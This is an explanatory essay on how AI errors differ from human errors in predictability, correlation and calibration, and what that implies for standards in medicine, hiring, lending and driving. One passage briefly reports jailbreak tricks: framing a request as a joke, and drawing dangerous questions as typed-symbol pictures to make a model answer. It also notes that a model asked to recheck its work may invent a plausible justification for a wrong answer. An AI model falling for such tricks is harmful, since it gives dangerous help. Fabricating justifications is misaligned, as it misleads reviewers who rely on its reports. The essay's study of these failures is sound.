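# How AI errors differ from human errors, and what that means for high-stakes work

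## What an error pattern is and how human errors are usually caught

An error rate is the share of cases that a worker, human or AI, gets wrong. People often judge whether an AI system is ready for medical, legal or financial work by whether its error rate is lower than that of the people who do the job now. An error pattern is a description of what the rate doesn't measure, which is which cases go wrong, what the wrong answers look like, and whether other workers get the same cases wrong. Some critics hold that AI errors have a worse pattern than human errors, so AI should err less often than people before anyone relies on it. Others reply that trained people have much the same faults, and that a machine's faults are easier to measure and fix.

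Suppose two assessors, Ruth and Martin, each decide 10,000 insurance claims and get 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Ruth's errors are all among about 300 unusual claims that involve foreign hospitals or contradictory documents, and she marks those claims as doubtful when she passes them on. Martin's errors are scattered among ordinary claims. He writes them up as confidently as his correct decisions, and his colleagues would make the same mistakes on the same files. A supervisor with time to reread 300 files can read every claim Ruth marked and correct most of her errors. A random sample of 300 of Martin's files will contain about three errors, and the supervisor may well agree with Martin about those.

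Three properties account for the difference. Predictability is how well someone can say, before the work begins, which cases will go wrong. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer catches before they do harm. It depends heavily on error cues, which are signs that an answer may be wrong, such as hesitation, vagueness or sloppy form. Error correlation is how much more often two workers fail on the same case than they would if their failures were unrelated. Ruth does well on predictability and detection and Martin does badly on all three, but their error rates don't show this difference.

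In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize how developers test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They point out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They also take a principle from aviation and nuclear engineering, which is to prefer a system whose failures people can foresee over one that seldom fails but surprises everyone when it does. That is too strong as a general rule, since it must also matter how rarely the second system fails. But the principle does imply that a worker with a higher error rate can be the safer one to employ.

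### Error correlation

Two assessors who have never met will still sometimes misjudge the same claim, so some overlap is no cause for suspicion. Suppose two people assess the same 10,000 claims, each with an error rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that both misjudge a given claim is 1% of 1%, so they will both misjudge about one claim in total. If they always err together, they will both misjudge the same 100. Error correlation measures where the pair falls between those extremes. It is 0 for one shared error, roughly 0.5 for 50, and 1 for 100.

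Counting how often two workers agree is a poor way to tell whether they make mistakes on the same cases, because accurate workers agree most of the time anyway. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of human and machine vision, calculates that two unrelated observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement a pair covers. For two observers who are each 95% accurate, agreement on 95.25% of cases would cover half the gap and earn a score of 0.5.

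The number of errors that two assessors would share by chance depends on how difficulty varies across the claims. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are hard and the rest easy, and that each assessor gets every easy claim right and does no better than a coin toss on the hard ones. Each still makes about 100 errors, but they will share about 50 of them because the same claims are hard for both, even if they have no common training and no influence on each other. A researcher who expected one shared error will report a correlation of about 0.5, while one who allows for difficulty will report none. The amount of agreement that a researcher expects from unrelated workers is called the independence baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same AI system or on systems that behave alike, can virtually disappear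 when the analyst chooses a different baseline.

The 50 claims are wrong under either baseline, so the baseline hardly matters for counting the harm, but it does matter for choosing the remedy. If the assessors' errors overlap because some claims are difficult, and someone can recognise a difficult claim on sight, the insurer can send those claims to a specialist. If the errors overlap because both assessors misread the policy in the same way, the insurer needs an assessor who learned the job elsewhere.

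Two assessors can also fail on the same case in different ways. If the correct payment is $4,000 and one writes $2,000 while the other writes $6,000, anyone who compares the files will see that something is wrong. If both write $2,000, their agreement makes the wrong figure look right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this more dangerous kind of overlap by taking the questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models choosing randomly among them would match a third of the time. The models in the study matched well above that rate on average, including models from different companies.

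### Calibration and discrimination

If a worker gives a confidence rating with each answer, a reviewer can use the ratings to help spot errors, provided the ratings are good. They can be good in two ways, which people often confuse.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When someone is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on rainy days and dry ones.

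An AI system that answers 1,000 questions, gives 90% confidence to every answer, and gets 900 right is calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But it does not discriminate at all between right and wrong answers, because it gives them all the same confidence. A reviewer with time to check 250 answers has no reason to pick one over another and will find about 25 of the 100 errors. A second system, also right on 900, gives 98% confidence to 750 answers, of which 15 are wrong, and 66% confidence to the other 250, of which 85 are wrong. It is calibrated too, but the reviewer can check the 250 less confident answers and find 85 of the 100 errors.

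Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every example can look well calibrated and still give no information about which answers are wrong. This can happen at any level of accuracy. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tests language models in African languages, uses the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence. The usual score for discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. That model scores 0.5, no better than chance, while the system with the two confidence levels scores about 0.83.

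A system can also have good discrimination without being well calibrated. Suppose it assigns 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones. It is far too confident in the wrong answers, but its scores separate them perfectly from the right ones, so a reviewer who knows the pattern can catch every error. Discrimination is therefore more useful for finding errors. Calibration matters more for deciding whether to act on a single answer or estimating how many errors to expect in a batch.

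Finlay and colleagues train models to report their confidence twice, once before working on a problem and once after answering it. The first figure is an estimate of how likely the model is to solve this sort of problem, which a manager needs to decide who should get the case. The second is an estimate of how likely this particular answer is to be right, which a reviewer needs. A worker could make one of these estimates well and the other poorly.

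### What ordinary review takes for granted

People have long experience of catching each other's mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long get careless, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments. Schneier and Sanders (2025) give these examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, along with copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appellate courts. They argue that such measures work because human errors have a familiar pattern. Errors occur at the edge of what a person knows, cluster together, and increase with fatigue and distraction. People also tend to admit ignorance where they make errors, so someone who makes mistakes in calculus will often answer "I don't know" to a question about it.

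Most safeguards in an ordinary office depend on some part of that pattern. The clearest example is referral of hard cases, which requires the worker, or whoever wrote the referral rule, to know which cases are hard. Referral can work in Ruth's office but not in Martin's, because nobody there would refer the right files.

A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers make errors on different cases. If their errors are unrelated and each has an error rate of 1%, about one error in every 10,000 claims gets past both. If the second reader shares all of the first reader's errors, 100 get past, and the insurer is paying for a second reader who catches nothing. Second readers also slow down where a passage is muddled or a figure looks odd, but they have no reason to slow down for a wrong answer that shows no such signs.

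Sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate, but sampling alone catches few errors. A supervisor who rereads 500 of 10,000 claims will find about five of the 100 that are wrong, whether the errors are Ruth's or Martin's. The sample helps the supervisor find the rest only if the errors cluster. When all five concern foreign hospitals, for example, the supervisor can pull every claim of that kind and find most of the other 95.

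People who supervise beginners assume that competence carries over predictably from one case to the next. A senior colleague reads everything a trainee writes, then less as errors become rare, because someone who has handled a hundred difficult claims can presumably manage an easy one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) doubts that AI can be trusted on the same basis, and argues that an AI system's abilities can have a different "shape" from a person's even when the two score the same on a test. A teacher who has watched a child count to 100 would see no need to check 83. But GPT-4, a 2023 model that the paper uses as its example, was markedly less accurate at a counting task when the correct answer was an improbable number such as 83 than when it was a probable one such as 100.

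An appeal can correct an error only if someone notices it and has a reason to complain. A claimant who received too little usually has a reason, but one who received too much does not. The person who hears the appeal must also be unlikely to repeat the original mistake.

All these assumptions are in dispute, for both people and AI. People's errors are less independent than the theory of the second reader requires: Geirhos and colleagues found that human observers who classified the same images failed on the same ones well beyond chance. A confident expert can also be wrong without showing any doubt. Schneier and Sanders describe AI errors as scattered across subjects and stated as confidently as correct answers, but their essay relies on examples rather than measurements, and they grant that some of the apparent strangeness is familiar. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly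 change a language model's answer, just as it can change how people answer an opinion poll.

### Copies of one language model

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers show the model an immense number of examples from across the internet and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. Further training then rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The weights can then stay fixed, and a company can copy them onto as many machines as it likes. A hospital, a bank and a school may all be using one model under different names, so a fault in the model can affect all of them. No human profession has an exact equivalent, because even two doctors who may have read the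 same textbooks have seen different patients and get tired on different days.

Copies of one model do not always give the same answer, however. The software usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times on each of 15 models, with the temperature at zero wherever the developer let users set it, which should remove that randomness. Results still varied from run to run, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way busy servers group requests.

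When a model gets a claim wrong, the cause may be chance on that run or a fault that every copy shares. Repetition helps with chance errors. If a model fails on a claim in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, a majority vote over five runs will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Schneier and Sanders recommend a similar method, asking the model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words, which a human colleague would not tolerate. But if the fault is in the weights and the model fails on that claim every time, all five runs will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

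Engineers often multiply the miss rates of separate checks. If two checks are independent and each misses 1% of errors, together they will miss one in 10,000. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model failed together too often to justify multiplying their failure rates.

An insurer that buys its second check from a different company may still get the same errors, because the companies train their models on much of the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that all the major models learn from large portions of the public internet, with its shared narratives and assumptions. It gives this as one possible reason their errors coincide, along with similar training on human feedback and similar underlying designs.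 If a mistake is common enough in public text, rival companies can each train it into their models without copying one another.

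## The case for requiring a lower error rate from AI than from people

Proponents of a stricter standard argue that AI makes different mistakes from people, and that safeguards built around human error tend to miss these mistakes. If reviewers catch a smaller share of a system's errors than of a person's, the system has to make fewer errors to be equally safe.

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not in their frequency or severity. A language model might be as likely to make a calculus error as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats. The problem is worse in work with many steps. A company that wants help with a business plan needs a model that can identify what makes a product profitable. It also needs to be sure that the model won't make mistakes about what money is, which no manager checks for in a human analyst.

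They also concede human-like faults other than sensitivity to wording. Language models tend to guess well-known place names when asked about obscure places, much as people reach for whatever comes to mind first. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Many tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on a person. Other tricks would not. For example, one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols. Ordinary safeguards should cope with the human-like errors, so the case for requiring a lower error rate from AI depends on how many of its errors are not human-like. The essay, which is about the models of early 2025, gives no estimate.

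Schneier and Sanders suggest two lines of research. One is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising a mistake more heavily when people would find it unintelligible. This could make a system safer without lowering its error rate. The other is to design new checks for the mistakes models make, such as the repeated questioning described above. They warn that a model asked to double-check its work may invent a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

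They don't propose a required error rate. They advise confining AI to work that suits its abilities, since people who make random and incomprehensible mistakes seldom get to make important decisions. But if an organisation means to use AI for such decisions anyway, and the new checks don't exist yet, requiring a lower error rate is the obvious way to compensate.

### Gaps that the user cannot see

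In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows how errors can look random to users and still have a definite structure. Gans uses "jagged" to mean that performance is uneven across tasks that look alike.

In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answer at scattered points. Everywhere else it estimates, by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side. The true answers wander randomly between those points, so the estimate is exact at a known point and least reliable halfway across a gap. For a task at distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). In a gap 8 units long, that comes to 0.875 one unit from the edge and 2 in the middle. In a gap 2 units long it never exceeds 0.5. The average over a whole gap is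 one-sixth of the gap's length. (Error here means the size of a miss, not the share of cases that go wrong, but a large enough miss is a wrong answer.)

The user doesn't know where the known points are. Two tasks may look much the same even though one is close to a known point and the other is far from any. A user who can't tell such tasks apart has to rely on the system for all of them or for none, and will probably decide based on its average performance.

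Gans uses a bridge to show how the average can mislead. The pylons are the known points, and the spans between them alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which sags. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone whose limit is 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is larger when known points fall at random, because the average task then lands in a gap twice as long as the average gap. In that case, an organisation that adopts a system because the error averaged across gaps is just within its tolerance would expose its staff to twice the error it meant to accept.

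Developers can add known points by using more data and computing power. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, but the walker's is still 36% higher, and 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Adding more randomly placed points likewise gives a finer version of the same irregular pattern, because nothing directs the new points towards the longest gaps. Gans thinks this helps explain why test scores can improve while surprising failures persist.

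The walker may not need to worry about relative unevenness, though. Someone with a limit of 6 metres can cross a bridge that averages 3.4 metres underfoot, however uneven it is. Denser coverage eventually makes the system good enough, but later than the engineer's average would suggest. The model therefore supports a stricter threshold for AI, but not a permanent objection to it.

A developer could also aim at the worst gaps. On a 10-metre stretch with one 8-metre span and one 2-metre span, a new pylon in the middle of the longer span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the shorter span cuts it only to 6.6. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres either way, so a developer whose customers look only at that figure has no reason to choose the longer span.

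Consistent accuracy matters most when a large error does disproportionately more harm than a small one, as it often does in medicine or law. Gans shows that a user can then be better off with a system that has a higher average error but fewer extreme errors. When mistakes are easy to correct, the system with the lower average error is the better choice.

The weak point in the argument about misleading averages is its assumption that the published score gives every gap equal weight, as if the test contained one question per gap. Gans believes that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers test AI, often come close to equal weighting, but his model doesn't establish that they do. If test-writers sampled tasks as users do, which Gans recommends, 80% of the questions would fall in the long gaps and the score would match users' experience. A hospital that tests a system on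 a random sample of its own past cases gets an unbiased average, so the inspection paradox gives it no reason to demand a lower error rate from the system than from its doctors.

The mathematics applies to people as well as machines. A doctor also knows some conditions well and reasons by analogy about the rest. But colleagues have a fair idea of where a doctor's gaps are, which could justify treating the two differently. Gans finds that a user who can see how reliable each answer is can benefit from a system too error-prone to rely on blindly, by using it on the short spans and avoiding the long ones. The case for a stricter standard therefore depends on AI's gaps being harder to see than people's.

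### Why a more accurate shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do harm in normal times, even if it is more accurate than each of the people it replaces. People who worry about monoculture often compare it to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical crops. That comparison misses this harm because it implies that a shared algorithm is an improvement until something unexpected happens.

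In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but every firm that uses it gets the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors.

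A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. One of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each human evaluator ranks that applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, so they miss the outstanding one whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which is 20% of the time. If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that chooses first misses the outstanding applicant 50% of the time. When it does, the second firm chooses between the two remaining applicants using an independent ranking. Its evaluator prefers the outstanding applicant 65% of the time. That is the 50% of cases in which the evaluator ranks that person first, plus half of the 30% in which that person is second, because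 half the time the first firm has already hired the applicant ranked above them. Both firms therefore miss 50% × 35%, or 17.5%, of the time, so the evaluators do better as a pair even though each is less accurate than the algorithm.

But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

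| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, when it could have had 41.25%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

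Two effects together produce the loss. First, a shared ranking leads the firm that chooses second to repeat the first firm's oversights, whereas an independent ranking would give it a new chance to spot someone the first firm missed. Second, a firm that switches to the algorithm is more likely to hire the best applicant before its rival can, and it doesn't take the harm to its rival into account when deciding to switch. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both effects are present, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off.

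A tool that everyone uses needs a stricter standard because it has to beat the combined judgment of the people it replaces, which is harder than beating any one of them. In the example, each evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant last 20% of the time. The two firms would gain by sharing the algorithm only if it made this mistake less than 17.5% of the time.

The margin may be small, though. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms and applicants whose quality ranges from 0 to 1, each firm's hire averages 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. A sufficiently accurate algorithm makes everyone better off. And under one standard model of how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm causes no loss, because the second name on the shared list is as good on average as the top remaining name on a new list.

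Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm picks its source of advice in its own interest, the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private advice, provided that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. Without the condition on ranking, there is no limit to the loss. Kleinberg and his coauthors call their result "rather reassuring". Half the value would be a large loss for many employers, but that is the worst case, and the losses in the worked examples are far smaller.

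The result is also narrower than the word "monoculture" suggests. It depends on firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't carry over directly to diagnosis, where one hospital's correct reading of a scan doesn't take a patient away from another. It would also apply equally to two firms that hired the same human consultant, as Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge when they extend their concern to any highly correlated evaluations. The result counts against AI in particular only if AI makes firms' judgments more alike than they already were.

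### One person refused everywhere

A loan applicant needs only one lender to say yes. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single lender who turns someone down for a silly reason has not usually wronged them. A screening tool might, for example, reject graduates of a certain college because the few in its training data happened to default. The lender loses good customers, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. (Refusing someone because of their race does wrong them, and so does ignoring criteria that the lender promised to use.) If every lender uses the tool, however, those graduates can't borrow at all. Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of so much of life requires a justification, and that lenders can't justify it with a rule that doesn't even serve their own interests.

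Creel and Hellman give the example of 1,000 applicants for a job, ten of whom are qualified. One system picks out nine of the ten and misses Juan. Another misses only Alice. Each is wrong about one applicant in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If ten employers all use the system that misses Juan, he gets ten refusals. Creel and Hellman propose that employers choose at random among equally good systems for each decision. Juan and Alice would then each have about a one in 1,000 chance of ten refusals, although each employer would still make one mistake per 1,000 applicants.

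The harm in this example changes a great deal while the error rate stays the same. That is good evidence that error rates leave out something important, but it is a less direct argument for requiring lower ones. A lower rate would put fewer people in Juan's position but would not help those still in it. Variety would help them, and a lower error rate looks more like a substitute for when variety isn't available.

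*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every decision-maker fails the same person, which it calls "systemic failure." It divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if failures were unrelated. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, unrelated failures would leave 0.1% wrongly rejected by all three. If the real figure is 2%, the score is 20. If all three use the same system, the real figure is 10% and the score is 100. Dividing by the expected rate keeps systems that are merely inaccurate from looking correlated. The score doesn't account for how hard each case is, so a score above 1 may only mean that some cases are hard for everybody.

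Bommasani and colleagues' experiments deal with that problem by comparing systems that face the same cases. Using US census records, they trained three simple models to predict whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line, and whether the person had health insurance. The models learned from the same people's records in one condition and from different people's records in the other. Across this and two other datasets, training on the same records generally, but not always, increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. On the German credit records, error rates were almost the same in both conditions, so a comparison of accuracy would have missed the effect. The census results also showed more overlap for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for fairness between groups could miss it too.

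The results were mixed for shared foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In a test on photographs of faces, systems built on the same foundation model shared fewer failures than systems trained from scratch on the photographs alone. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suspect that the foundation model's broader training kept it from picking up quirks of that set of photographs. The models were small by today's standards, and the experiments are evidence that shared components can produce shared failures, but weaker evidence that they always do.

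Human employers also turn down the same people, because employers have similar needs or prejudices. But Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, which suggests a person one firm rejects out of prejudice has a reasonable chance at another. If most firms used the same algorithm, it could remove that chance.

Whether choosing at random among AI systems helps the people they fail depends on why the systems fail. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that don't all fail on the same person. If a model fails on someone because of chance in the training process, retraining with different random choices can produce one that gets the person right. If the dataset contains nobody like that person, retraining won't help. A dataset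 of 1,000 randomly chosen people has about a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's qualified members. With 5,000 people, the chance is below 1%. Rival companies that train models on much the same public text could all have the same gap in their data, and choosing among their models at random would do little for the people missing from it.

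### The claims of fact that the stricter standard needs

None of these works tests AI against trained professionals on the same high-stakes cases. The stricter standard needs that comparison, because a fault that people have to the same degree is no reason to ask more of AI. It relies on the following claims:

1. AI systems show more difficulty discordance than people with the same error rate. That is, they more often fail on cases that people expect to be easy while succeeding on cases that people expect to be hard. This does harm mainly because nobody thinks to check the easy cases.
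2. People are worse at predicting which cases an AI system will get wrong than at predicting which cases a colleague will get wrong. Without this, a manager could route work around AI's gaps as managers already do with staff.
3. Reviewers catch a smaller share of AI errors than of human errors. This claim would be enough to justify a lower error rate even if all the others were false.
4. AI systems fail on the same cases as one another more often than professionals with the same training do, after allowing for the difficulty of the cases. The arguments about hiring and about being refused everywhere both depend on this.
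5. Having another AI system check the work does not make up for the errors that human reviewers miss.
6. A fault that every copy of a system shares does serious harm before anyone finds and repairs it.

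## The case for judging AI and people by the same results

Supporters of the stricter standard assume that human workers err on hard cases, show doubt when unsure, and make different mistakes from their colleagues. Opponents think few real professionals fit that description, and would judge AI and people the same way, by how much harm their errors do.

### Harm avoided and harm caused

People often fail at routine work. More than 90% of car crashes result from human error, such as speeding or misjudging what another driver will do, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Nidhi Kalra, a researcher on that report, survived a serious crash at 19 that began when a driver making a routine merge failed to see her in his blind spot.

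Professionals can also confidently make the same mistakes as one another. A doctor who blogs as hitdoc recalls patients who were treated according to the best medical knowledge of the time, which was wrong, and complains that the system rewards confident agreement with the consensus over admitting doubt. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites studies in which hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. An applicant with an accent may therefore be underrated at every firm, even if none of them uses software. These examples show that people have the faults that critics find in AI, but not that they have them to the same degree.

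If people perform worse than supporters of the stricter standard assume, holding AI back lets avoidable harm continue. Suppose a hospital group's doctors read 100,000 scans a year, and 5,000 of their wrong readings get past every check and affect someone's treatment. An AI system would make 4,000 such errors, 1,000 of them on the same scans as the doctors' errors. Switching to the AI would spare 4,000 patients a year and harm 3,000 whom the doctors would have read correctly, so 1,000 fewer people would be harmed. If the hospitals insist on a system that makes half as many errors as the doctors, and the developer needs three years to build it, there will be 3,000 more harmful misreadings in that time than if they had switched immediately.

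The 3,000 patients can trace their misread scans to the machine, which makes them more visible than the 4,000 who never learn that a doctor would have misread theirs. The count is fair only if it covers errors that remain after review, as this one does.

Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves did this kind of count for self-driving cars by modeling 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when the technology is nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures.

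The 10% advantage contributes little to those totals. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so cars that were 10% safer would save about 3,700 lives a year even if they drove every mile. Saving 1.1 million lives over 50 years means saving an average of 22,000 a year. Most of the benefit comes from putting the cars on the road early, because they improve as they drive more miles and the public takes decades to buy them. The argument is weaker for work in which a system can improve without making real decisions. For example, a developer can test an AI on old scans whose outcomes are known.

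Kalra doesn't conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver. A crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry and costs more lives than a delay would, so she favours a threshold somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse co-founded a self-driving car company, which RAND says had no influence on the research.)

In medicine, some advocates now want to remove the human check as well. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla argue for this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece that the medical journal JAMA published in August 2026. They say generative AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing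 chronic disease. They also argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, having doctors correct it will probably make the results worse. If so, requiring a doctor's review to guard against AI's odd errors would do harm.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and that nobody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them. His argument is about the role of doctors and doesn't address how many errors they or AI make. The physician Sumant Ranji raises a more relevant caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He draws on medicine's decades of experience in measuring the quality of care, which distinguishes the process of care from its outcome. Prescribing according to a guideline is part of the process, so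 judging AI by results also requires knowing whether its patients did better.

### Finding and repairing a machine's faults

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compares the work that went into two studies he co-wrote, one of human bias and one of algorithmic bias.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand measured bias among hiring managers by answering real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of them under distinctively black names. After months of faxing applications, they found that white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks. But they couldn't tell from the average which firms were at fault, and nobody has found a quick way to change managers' minds. Training against implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best, according to Mullainathan.

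The other study examined an algorithm that had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, and it estimated how sick a patient was from past spending on their care. Because society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs. Mullainathan and his colleagues found this by comparing its output across a very large number of patients, without needing secrecy or fake identities. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would fix it.

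Ordinary errors are also easier to measure and correct in AI systems than in people. Suppose an insurer tests an AI system on 10,000 old claims with known answers, and it gets 100 wrong. The insurer can be fairly sure that the error rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the result holds for every copy that runs in the same set-up. To learn as much about each of 500 human assessors, the insurer would need every assessor to work through 10,000 test claims, or 5 million in total. Large tests also make rare faults easier to find. If a fault affects only a type of claim that makes up one in 1,000, a random test of 10,000 claims will almost certainly include some of that type, while a test of 200 has an 82% chance of including none. Once the insurer knows about the fault, one update can reach every copy, whereas it would have to retrain 500 people individually.

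A fault that is easy to find can still go unnoticed for years if nobody looks. The health algorithm's manufacturer had no wish to discriminate, but the algorithm was in use on a huge scale before outside researchers examined it. Its fault was also unusually easy to repair because it came from a single choice, using spending to measure sickness. A language model that misreads foreign hospital bills may have no single setting that causes the mistake, and retraining it to read those bills correctly could change its answers to other questions.

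Mullainathan's optimism depends on "proper regulation", which he said did not exist in 2019. Companies would have to keep the data they used to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors would have to examine it. In an earlier paper, Mullainathan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Cass Sunstein also argued that, with the right safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination far easier to detect.

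Critics doubted that the safeguards would come. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, objected in Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) that private companies own the algorithms and citizens have no power to examine them. Her objection is compatible with Mullainathan's point, since even a machine that is easy to test can be tested only by people who have access to it. Abeba Birhane, a researcher in Dublin, thought developers should first ask whether a tool is necessary at all.

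A repair to an AI system can also improve the number that an auditor checks without improving the system's decisions. Manish Raghavan, who led a study of 19 companies that sold hiring software, told Fortune (2019) that the companies' customers might well be recruiting more diverse staff, but that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones.

Generative AI makes the argument harder to sustain, because its inputs and answers are open-ended. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, as Digital Health Insights reports. The FDA is considering an assessment of competence instead, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. It may also accept more uncertainty before approval and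 rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Regulators would then treat AI more like people, but partly because they can't test these devices as thoroughly as they tested older software.

### How a shared algorithm can help applicants

Raghavan and Hedden now think critics of monoculture have overstated the danger that a shared algorithm will reject the same people everywhere, although Raghavan helped write the 2021 proof that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hiring. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Different rankings don't protect an individual either, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm's favourite is a different person. A single shared ranking also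 makes discrimination easier to trace, because with many rankings the outcome depends on how they interact and on which firm hires first.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that applicants can be better off on average when firms share an algorithm. In the paper's model, the number of places is fixed, every firm wants the best applicants, and each applicant has a favourite firm. A firm makes an offer to anyone whose score is above its bar, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

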